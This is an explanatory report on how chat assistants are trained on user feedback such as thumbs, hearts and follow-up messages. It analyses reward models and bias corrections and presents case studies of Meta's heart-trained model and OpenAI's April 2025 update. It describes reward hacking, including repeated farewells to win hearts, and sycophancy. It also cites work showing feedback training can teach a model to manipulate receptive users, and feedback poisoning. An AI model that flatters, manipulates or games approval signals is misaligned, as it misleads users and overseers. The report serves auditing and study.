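# Auditing the Origins of User Feedback Used to Train Chat Assistants

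## How does a user's reaction become part of a model's training?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI is a large language model, a program that writes a reply to whatever a person types. Companies build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It can then continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples of good answers from people or earlier models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updates to ChatGPT this way, with scores based on, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether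 users like it.

Companies need data from users to find out what users like. People who talk to public chat products therefore also help develop them, and *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback buttons in chat interfaces, calls these people "participants in their iteration". User feedback can help models correct faulty answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise faulty answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. These figures are rough because they come from an automated judge that agreed only weakly with human annotators on this material. The complaint also helped with answers in which the researchers had planted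 the errors themselves, where the judge was much more reliable.

### What companies can record

A feedback signal is anything a user does that a company records and can turn into a score for an answer. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company treats as a judgement, such as copying an answer or coming back the next day.

| Signal | What it records | When it arrives |
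|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer | Usually soon after reading |
| Heart | A warm reaction to one answer | Soon after reading, often as the conversation closes |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers to the same prompt the user prefers | Before the conversation goes on |
| Follow-up message | A correction, complaint, rephrased request or word of thanks | The next turn |
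| Copying | That the user took the text somewhere else | Seconds or minutes later |
| Edit | Which words the user changed before using the text | Minutes to days later, if the company can see the document |
| Return visit | That the user came back to the product | The next day, or weeks later |

The later a signal arrives, the harder it is to attribute to a particular answer. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one message, while a return visit reflects everything the user did with the product and much that happened away from it.

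Follow-up messages that carry feedback are far more common than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of messages were renewed attempts that carried some feedback, including refinements of the first request, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Some complaints are not about the quality of the answer. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is revealing something about himself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues set praise aside and used a model to identify which of the remaining messages would apply to anyone with the same question, which came to 47.9%. The rest may help to personalise an assistant but are a poor guide for a model that serves everyone.

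### From one click to a changed model

When a user taps the thumbs-up on an answer, the company stores much more than the tap. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs rating can make the entire conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's commercial products, states that when a user gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the whole conversation, along with custom styles, preferences and model settings, for up to five years.

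Next, the stored answer is given a label. The fullest public account of this process comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the hearts that users gave to Meta AI. A thumbs-up can be used the same way. (A heart is better counted as an explicit signal, because a user has to press on the message and choose it, though the researchers call it implicit.) They labeled each answer with a heart 1 and each answer without one 0. They paired each label with the answer, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

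Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. A random sample of a million messages would contain roughly a thousand hearts, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 100,000 of its million examples. A model trained on this sample will overestimate how often users tap the heart, although it can still rank one answer above another. A zero in the data means that the user didn't tap the heart, but that user may still have liked the answer very much.

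The team used these examples to train a reward model, which predicts how well users will receive an answer. They took a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and replaced its last layer so that it produced a single number instead of text. The reward model can score answers that no user has seen, so the team can use a limited set of past reactions to predict reactions to any number of new answers.

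Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the policy, which is the model in training, treated as a rule that turns a conversation into an answer. In Meta's set-up, the policy was a larger Llama model. It wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward models scored them, and the training program used the preferred one to update the policy, over some 10,000 rounds. The reward model for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, the one for safety 0.3, and the one for hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. A further term penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form of this objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β lets the policy move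 further from the starting model to increase its reward, which can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

OpenAI has said less about its method. In an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Lambert (2025) inferred in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the company had trained a reward model to predict these ratings.

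OpenAI says it evaluates a model before release with tests on fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions with its own experts, safety checks and finally a small A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of the product and compares the results. In the A/B test, the company looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. At Meta, Han and colleagues used the heart model to score the answers of ten earlier model versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that A/B tests had measured. They propose using the score to block releases that users would like less.

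User approval can thus be used twice, first as a training target and then as a test of the result. If something has distorted users' reactions, an A/B test that counts the same reactions will be distorted in the same way, and the model will appear to succeed.

After the new model is released, users react to its answers, and the company can log those reactions for the next round of training. By then, the users have some experience with earlier models. A model's habits can also carry over into later training without any change in users' tastes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that training had rewarded a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and that the habit reappeared in a later model's fine-tuning data.

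### The two basic formulas

A reward model learns by reducing a loss, a number that is large when its predictions are bad. For single ratings such as hearts, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[ z · log p(x, y) + (1 − z) · log(1 − p(x, y)) ]

Here x is the conversation up to and including the latest prompt, y is the answer, and z is the label, 1 for a reaction and 0 for none. p(x, y) is the model's estimate of the probability that the answer receives the reaction, and log is the natural logarithm. Because z is either 1 or 0, one half of the expression is always zero. If the user tapped the heart and the model had predicted 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it had predicted 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, and training raises the estimate.

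Pairs need a different formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. Each of two items has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one of them is its share of the two strengths added together. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, that share depends only on the difference between the scores. The loss is then:

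L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The judge chose answer y⁺ and rejected y⁻. The reward model gives each answer a score r, which can be any number, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference t between the scores into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

If a cheerful user or a pleasant topic raises the scores of both answers in a pair by the same amount, the effect cancels out in the Bradley–Terry loss. It does not cancel out in binary cross-entropy, which trains the model to predict which conversations received a heart, and the reason for a heart may have little to do with the answer. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Hearts also depend on each user's propensity, the probability that someone who holds an opinion of an answer expresses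 it in a recorded way.

Companies have far more single ratings than pairs, because a pair requires the product to write two answers and the user to compare them. Some methods can train on single ratings directly. One is KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer and no separate reward model. It measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under the starting model, compares this with a reference value for answers in general, and pushes desirable answers above the reference and undesirable ones below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded a leading pair-based method on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one model, it still beat the pair-based method after they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the rest more weight to compensate. This tolerance for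 unbalanced data suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where one kind may greatly outnumber the other. But every answer in those experiments had a rating, whereas most answers in a chat product have none, and KTO provides no way to tell what a user who left no rating thought.

Follow-up messages can also enter training in other ways. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the answer that the user complained about, then trained on the rewrite and the original as a pair. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used no ratings or reward model. They showed the model the user's next message and recalculated how probable each word of its earlier answer now was. They then trained the model to favor the words that had become more probable and avoid those that had become less probable. After training on 14,000 real conversations, one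 of their models improved on every benchmark they tried. An auditor who asks only for a company's reward-model data would miss feedback used this way.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Much of the feedback used to train chat models comes from paid annotators. According to Lambert, a company signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor's annotators compare answers and deliver their choices in weekly batches. Meta trained its helpfulness model on comparisons of this kind.

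An annotator usually judges answers to other people's questions, following guidelines that the company wrote. Users judge answers to their own questions and follow no guidelines. They can often tell better than an annotator whether an answer met their need, but a user who hoped for a particular answer is a poor judge of whether it is true. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests) probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer.

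Users and paid annotators overlap somewhat. In an early interface at Anthropic, the annotator also held the conversation and chose between two answers at the end of it, because a conversation of many turns cannot easily continue unless the person who writes the prompts also picks the answer to build on. Annotators may also use the same assistants in their own time. They are not a neutral standard against which to measure users, either. Lambert lists as open questions whether labelling all day shifts a person's preferences and whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values. For an audit, annotators differ from users mainly because the company can know who they are, what instructions they had and which batch they worked on.

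### Provenance and contamination

The provenance of a feedback signal is its history: which model wrote the answer, under what settings, what the user had experienced before, and how the company processed the result. A provenance record is the data stored with the signal to preserve that history. Exposure is the user's past contact with a model or a behaviour, including how much and for how long. Current logs seem better suited to recording the model and its settings than the user's exposure. Anthropic keeps the conversation and the model settings, but it removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This is good for privacy, but it also means that nobody can tell from such a record whether a rating came from a newcomer or from someone with two years of daily use.

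Feedback is contaminated when selection, manipulation or the model's influence on the user has made it worse evidence of quality. A user can sincerely love an answer and still give contaminated feedback.

Selection can make ratings misleading even when users' preferences stay the same. It occurs when the people and occasions that produce ratings differ from the rest. At Meta, the one message in a thousand that receives a heart is not typical, and users often give hearts to end a conversation warmly. A company adds further selection when it filters the data or samples some conversations more heavily than others.

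Influence occurs when the model changes a user's judgement before the company records it. For example, users of an assistant that praises every question might come to expect praise and give low ratings to a successor that doesn't offer it. The company would then read those ratings as a fault in the successor. Influence can also happen within one conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed in simulations that training on user feedback can teach a model to identify and manipulate the users whose approval it can win that way, while treating others normally.

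*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrated that a person could deliberately change a model's behaviour for all its users with only ordinary prompts and ratings. Hundreds of examples were enough, and honest feedback in the same data did not remove the effect. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, lists this practice as "feedback poisoning". Han and colleagues knew that some of Meta's feedback was adversarial, but they left it in the heart model's training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the harm.

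Different causes of a change in feedback can look the same in a chart of approval rates. Suppose that flattering answers get more thumbs-up this year than last. New users who enjoy flattery may have joined, or a few hundred accounts may be acting together. Existing users may also have come to like flattery more, which would be preference drift, a change over time in what the same people reward. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs information that the ratings don't contain: who rated in each period, what those people had been exposed to, and which accounts behaved alike.

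"Provenance auditing" is a convenient name for tracing where feedback came from, but it does not appear to be an established discipline with its own standards. It draws on security research into poisoned data, randomised experiments, dataset documentation and data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a model to behave as it does. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes a related checklist of what companies should disclose: how they selected and trained their evaluators, how they chose the examples, what kinds of feedback they used, how they checked its quality and, where examples came from a public application, what they did to prevent poisoning. These items concern selection and manipulation, but none covers which models the evaluators had used beforehand.

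## What does a thumbs-up measure?

A user who taps the thumbs-up has liked an answer and chosen to say so. To work out how many users liked the answer, a company needs to know both the number of thumbs-ups and how likely users are to react. That likelihood varies with the person, the task and the answer itself.

### Who reacts

Most users never rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. How often users give feedback depends heavily on how a product asks for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial that collected feedback on each completed analysis rather than on each message.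 Its eleven users submitted 96 feedback reports over 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5%.

People with strong opinions are more likely to give feedback. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through manual tasks. The average rating was 3.44, but the ratings clustered around 1 and 5, so few were close to the average.

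Different kinds of feedback can also give opposite impressions. Most of the rated conversations with the task assistants scored above 3, but follow-up messages can be much more negative. At Google, about 7% of the developers' turns expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive. Differences between the products may explain some of the gap, but Nam and colleagues also suggest that users often have to complain to get a better answer and rarely need to praise a good one. Satisfaction doesn't establish accuracy either, because, as they warn, a satisfied user may have received a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

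### Weighting the clicks

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 warm answers and 1,000 terse ones. The warm answers satisfy 60% of users and the terse ones 70%. Satisfied users click the thumbs-up on 4% of warm answers but only 1% of terse ones, because warmth encourages them to react. Dissatisfied users do not click. The company sees 24 clicks for warm answers and 7 for terse ones, and concludes that users prefer warmth by more than three to one.

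If the company knows the propensities, it can correct the error by dividing each count by the matching propensity, which gives 24 / 0.04 = 600 for warm answers and 7 / 0.01 = 700 for terse ones. This is inverse propensity weighting, a standard tool in survey statistics. Each click on a warm answer represents 25 satisfied users, and each click on a terse one represents 100, most of whom did not click. The method fails for any kind of answer that never gets a click, because there is nothing to multiply. It is also noisy when clicks are rare. The terse answers could easily have received 4 or 10 clicks by chance instead of 7, which would have changed the estimate to 400 or 1,000.

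The correction is only as accurate as the propensities it uses. The next table keeps the same 24 and 7 clicks but changes the propensities the company assumes.

| Assumed propensity, warm | Assumed propensity, terse | Estimated satisfied, warm | Estimated satisfied, terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (correct) | 1% (correct) | 600 | 700 |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 1,000 | 292 |
| 4% | 1.25% | 600 | 560 |
| 8% | 1% | 300 | 700 |

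The second row uses a single average rate for all satisfied users. It implies that every warm answer satisfied its reader, which should make an analyst suspicious. The third row looks reasonable, but an error of a quarter of a percentage point has reversed the ranking.

A company cannot read the right propensities off its click counts. Twenty-four clicks on 1,000 answers could come from 600 satisfied users who click 4% of the time or from 300 who click 8% of the time. Counting thumbs-down as well does not settle it, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out. Let n be the number of answers on some topic, q the share that satisfy, a the rate at which satisfied users respond and b the rate at which dissatisfied users respond. The expected counts are:

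thumbs-up = n · q · a

thumbs-down = n · (1 − q) · b

There are two equations and three unknowns (q, a and b). If 1,000 answers receive 24 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, 60% of the answers may have satisfied users, with everyone responding 4% of the time. The same counts would result if only 30% of the answers satisfied users, with satisfied users responding 8% of the time and the others about 2.3% of the time.

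Morandi and Viswanathan used a simulation to measure how much uneven response rates distort thumbs ratings, with scores from the language model GPT-4 in place of users' real opinions. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated thumbs were positive because dissatisfied users responded more often. Weighting by each topic's overall response rate raised the estimated share of good answers to 38%. The researchers then added rough outside knowledge that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often. This raised the estimate to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%.

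This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from between 2% and 12%, so the outside knowledge was centred on the right value. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond, the method's assumption that they differ led it to miss the true figure by 12.5 percentage points, while ordinary weighting missed by 0.2. A company can check for such errors by having people judge a small set of answers, whether or not any user reacted to them.

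### Learning from silence

Implicit feedback such as copying is even harder to interpret, because it has no equivalent of a thumbs-down. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method meant to estimate opinion and propensity together. It divides answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was "active", meaning ready to copy a good one.

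| Group | Liked the answer | Active | Copy recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Only the first row leaves a trace in the logs, and the other three look identical, which causes two problems that a company has to solve together. The first is that treating every uncopied answer as disliked miscounts users who were satisfied but silent. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples avoid that mistake, but they usually assume that all liked answers are equally likely to show up as positive. The second problem is that this assumption favours the kinds of answers people tend to copy, such as useful facts, over pleasant chats, which people seldom copy however much they enjoyed them. Standard propensity methods allow for such differences,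 but they need some definite dislikes and have to treat silence as dislike when there are none.

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is active. For an answer that nobody copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is:

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

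The numerator is the chance that a user likes the answer and stays passive. The denominator is the chance that the user doesn't copy the answer, whatever the reason. Training uses the cross-entropy loss for single ratings, with a label of 1 on copied answers and w instead of 0 on uncopied ones. The propensity network learns in the same way from the estimated chance that the user was active. The program computes the group probabilities, holds them fixed while it updates both networks, and repeats.

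With the correct values for the warm answers, p = 0.6 and t = 0.04, w is 0.59. The 976 silent users then count as 576 satisfied users, and the 24 who clicked bring the total to 600 out of 1,000, which matches p = 0.6. If the networks instead estimate p = 0.3 and t = 0.08, w is 0.283, the silent users count as 276 satisfied users, and the total is 300, which matches p = 0.3 equally well. The clicks determine only the product of p and t, so finding each value requires something else, such as the design of the networks or information already in the language model.

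Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they knew every user's opinion. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to be correct. The underlying model also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether the user is active, and that copying an answer always means approval. That last assumption fails when a user misclicks or copies a ridiculous answer to show a friend.

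The method did well in tests on three public datasets of rated answers, where the researchers hid the ratings and simulated the clicks. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, its predictions explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 75% for the best alternative and 55% for a model that treated a missing click as dislike. Removing half of the correction lowered the figure to 68% or 65%, depending on which half was removed. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the method explained 31%, compared with 28% for the best alternative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting rewards safely answered 93% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful content, compared with 84% when the rewards were based on treating a missing click as dislike.

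These tests used simulated clicks, however. The chance of a click depended only on whether the answer was good, so all good answers were equally likely to get one. Many good answers got no click, but the data had no gap between warm and terse answers, so the tests cannot show that the method handles such a gap. The researchers also did not test very rare clicks. In the experiment that varied the click rate, at least 10% of the good answers received one.

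### Reading the next message

A follow-up message gives a company more information than a click, and the company can collect it without asking users for anything, but it is hard to tell which messages are feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand, marking each message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information.

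By this definition, 30 of 34 second messages in the WildChat sample contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Praise was rare. In the LMSYS sample, feedback came mostly later in the conversation, while in WildChat it was spread more evenly. Refusals explained little of the feedback, since they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

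The researchers needed a model to label more than 109 conversations, but GPT-4o-mini did this badly. On fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Praise was also a doubtful sign of a good answer. Prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and those from LMSYS were also of lower quality. When the researchers read them, they found users praising a model for doing something it should have refused to do.

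They therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original prompts, either from the prompt alone or after seeing the first answer and the complaint. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 such answers at a time, and compared them with models trained on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. Across the two models and two sources of conversations, training on the complaint-based answers produced higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, but lower scores in all four on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 before training to 24.5 and 23.4.

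Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The targeted examples may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the training may teach a model to guess what the user has left unsaid, which helps when a question is vague and hurts when the instructions are precise. WildBench prompts average about 500 tokens (word fragments), compared with 92 for MT-Bench.

The researchers did not test either explanation directly, but their other results favour the second. A reward model preferred the complaint-based answer to a fresh one 19% of the time when given only the original LMSYS question, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. The complaint-based answers were responding to something the user had not yet said when they asked the question. Most of the damage appeared when the answer was based on the complaint. The choice of prompts did less harm. Fresh answers to prompts that had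 drawn complaints scored about the same on WildBench as fresh answers to random prompts in three of the four comparisons.

Some complaints reflect only one person's taste or the next step of a task. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps each user's feedback separate and looks for requests that recur across conversations. The paper reports better personalised answers, though so far only with 40 simulated users.

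### WildReward and its judgement calls

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used follow-up messages to train a reward model rather than to rewrite answers. In a first look at WildChat, they classified 82% of follow-ups as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in nearly every later message in the same collection. The two studies used different samples, but they also defined feedback differently. Peng and colleagues required clear evidence of an attitude, which an ordinary request for more detail does not provide.

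A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral level, which left about 186,000 examples, and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4. The reward model learns to predict the probabilities that an answer ranks above levels 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7.

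The paper describes the labelling as conservative, with unclear messages defaulting to neutral. But the printed instructions allow the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge the assistant's answer when a message is unclear. If it finds the answer excellent, it may record positive engagement, and if it finds the answer wrong or unsafe, it should record a rejection. Some labels that look like users' opinions may therefore be the labelling model's, and the paper does not report how many.

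The researchers then changed some labels in two steps that relied on further judgements. First, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns, assuming that a user who is happy before or after is probably happy in between. This added some 12,300 positive examples. A check of 20 cases supported the assumption in 18. They also used gpt-oss-120b to look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected about 572 labels.

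Correcting those 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the data, changed the 4-billion-parameter reward model substantially. The share of test cases in which it scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer rose from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, the share in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The researchers present the correction as noise removal, but it also replaced some users' verdicts with a policy about when a model should refuse. That policy may well be right, but an auditor would still want to know that it came from the developers.

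WildReward compares well with reward models trained on conventional comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length, against 62.8% for the best of eight rivals. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0% against 95.1% for the leader. For the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better model. Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the answer WildReward scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the answers.

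The feedback in WildChat evidently contains useful information about answer quality, but these results do not correct for who gave it. The researchers discarded neutral messages and built a reward model from the minority of turns in which a user reacted or seemed to. They did not estimate how users who showed no reaction would have judged the answers.

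## What happened when companies trained on user approval?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models on ordinary users' approval and published some of what followed. Meta trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to users' heart reactions, then compared them on live users. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the short-lived ChatGPT update of April 2025. Meta's study is better evidence of cause and effect, while OpenAI's case is more useful for understanding how a company decides when its user metrics look good but its own testers are uneasy.

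### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". When they read the responses that had received hearts, they found mostly encouraging messages, warm endings to conversations, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct.

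To test the link with long-term satisfaction, the researchers compared the share of answers each new user reacted to on the first day with whether that user was active again between days 8 and 14. They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, and controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning (an odds ratio of 1.08). The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

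Odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so 8% higher odds means a smaller rise in the share of users who return. If 40% of new users normally come back, 8% higher odds would make it 41.9%. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for such a rare reaction, and a new user can reach it by giving a heart to one answer out of ten. The regression therefore mostly compares people who give hearts with people who don't. Someone who came for company or was enjoying the novelty might be more likely both to give a heart and to return, so Meta can't tell from the correlation whether a model that earns more hearts would bring more people back.

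### What changed as hearts counted for more

The heart reward model had an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations more recent than its training data, meaning it scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen answer without one 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone or style. It also tended to penalise proper refusals, and filtering barely reduced this bias.

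Meta tested three versions of its chat model: a "baseline" with no weight on hearts, a "moderate" version with a weight of 0.1 and an "aggressive" version with a weight of 0.3. It assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline (0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
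| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. Almost 999,000 of every million answers still received no heart. The extra hearts don't necessarily come from additional satisfied users, since warmer answers may also have made users more likely to react.

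The published significance test has a flaw. Meta randomised users, but the test treats every prompt as an independent trial. Prompts from one person are not independent, because someone who likes giving hearts may give several. The usual correction multiplies the variance by:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals of 7 to 187 additional hearts per million for the moderate version and 187 to 374 for the aggressive version. If clustering increased the variance by just 17%, the moderate result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of about 0.02 would increase the variance that much. The aggressive result would remain significant even if the variance increased almost ninefold, so that version's 28% gain is very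 probably real. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is much less certain by itself, though the larger gain at the higher weight supports it.

Han and colleagues report no retention results for the three versions, although retention was one of the reasons for choosing hearts. The regression suggests that any effect would have been tiny. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to return at the rate the regression found, this increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. At a normal return rate of 40%, that is about one more returning user in 20,000. A warmer model could still raise or lower retention in ways that hearts don't capture.

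### What Meta gave up

The researchers report a helpfulness loss of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, where only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave those differences unchanged but make the percentage losses almost vanish. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the baseline's 0.07 lead over the moderate version means it would win about 52% of comparisons, and its 0.25 lead over the aggressive version means it would win about 56%. This conversion is rough, since it uses average scores and assumes that the reward model predicts annotators' choices well, but it suggests a modest loss for the moderate version and a noticeable one for the aggressive version.

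Safety violations rose by just over one percentage point in both versions. The researchers found that hearts generally aligned with helpfulness but tended to conflict with safety. They attribute the losses partly to a limited "optimization budget", meaning that the more training pushes a model towards hearts, the less it can improve on everything else.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. When one user expressed gratitude, the baseline replied with ordinary good wishes, while the moderate version wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". When another was having a bad day, both versions offered to listen, but the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind and the moderate version with reassurance and a list of resources.

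Among the ten most common uses, the heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Hearts in the training data had also been concentrated in these uses. The overall figure of 28% is therefore weak evidence of whether the model became better or worse at other tasks, such as explaining a tax form.

The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. When a user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with another farewell. It learned this from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model could say goodbye without having had a pleasant conversation first, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

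Han and colleagues list visible reward hacking only for the aggressive version, because they saw no repeated farewells in the moderate one. Yet the moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Some users may prefer fewer questions, but a reviewer who looked only for absurd conversations would have missed these changes at the lower weight.

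The farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each of these was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the warmer tone is the most likely cause. Removing the farewells would still leave the harder problem of judging whether the warmer answers were better.

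The researchers suggest that a later version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two scores. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not in the middle of a request. They did not test this change, and it would do less to prevent flattery that annotators also like.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The April update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including ones involving memory of past conversations and newer data.

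The fullest account of how OpenAI chose the final version is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success at the company.

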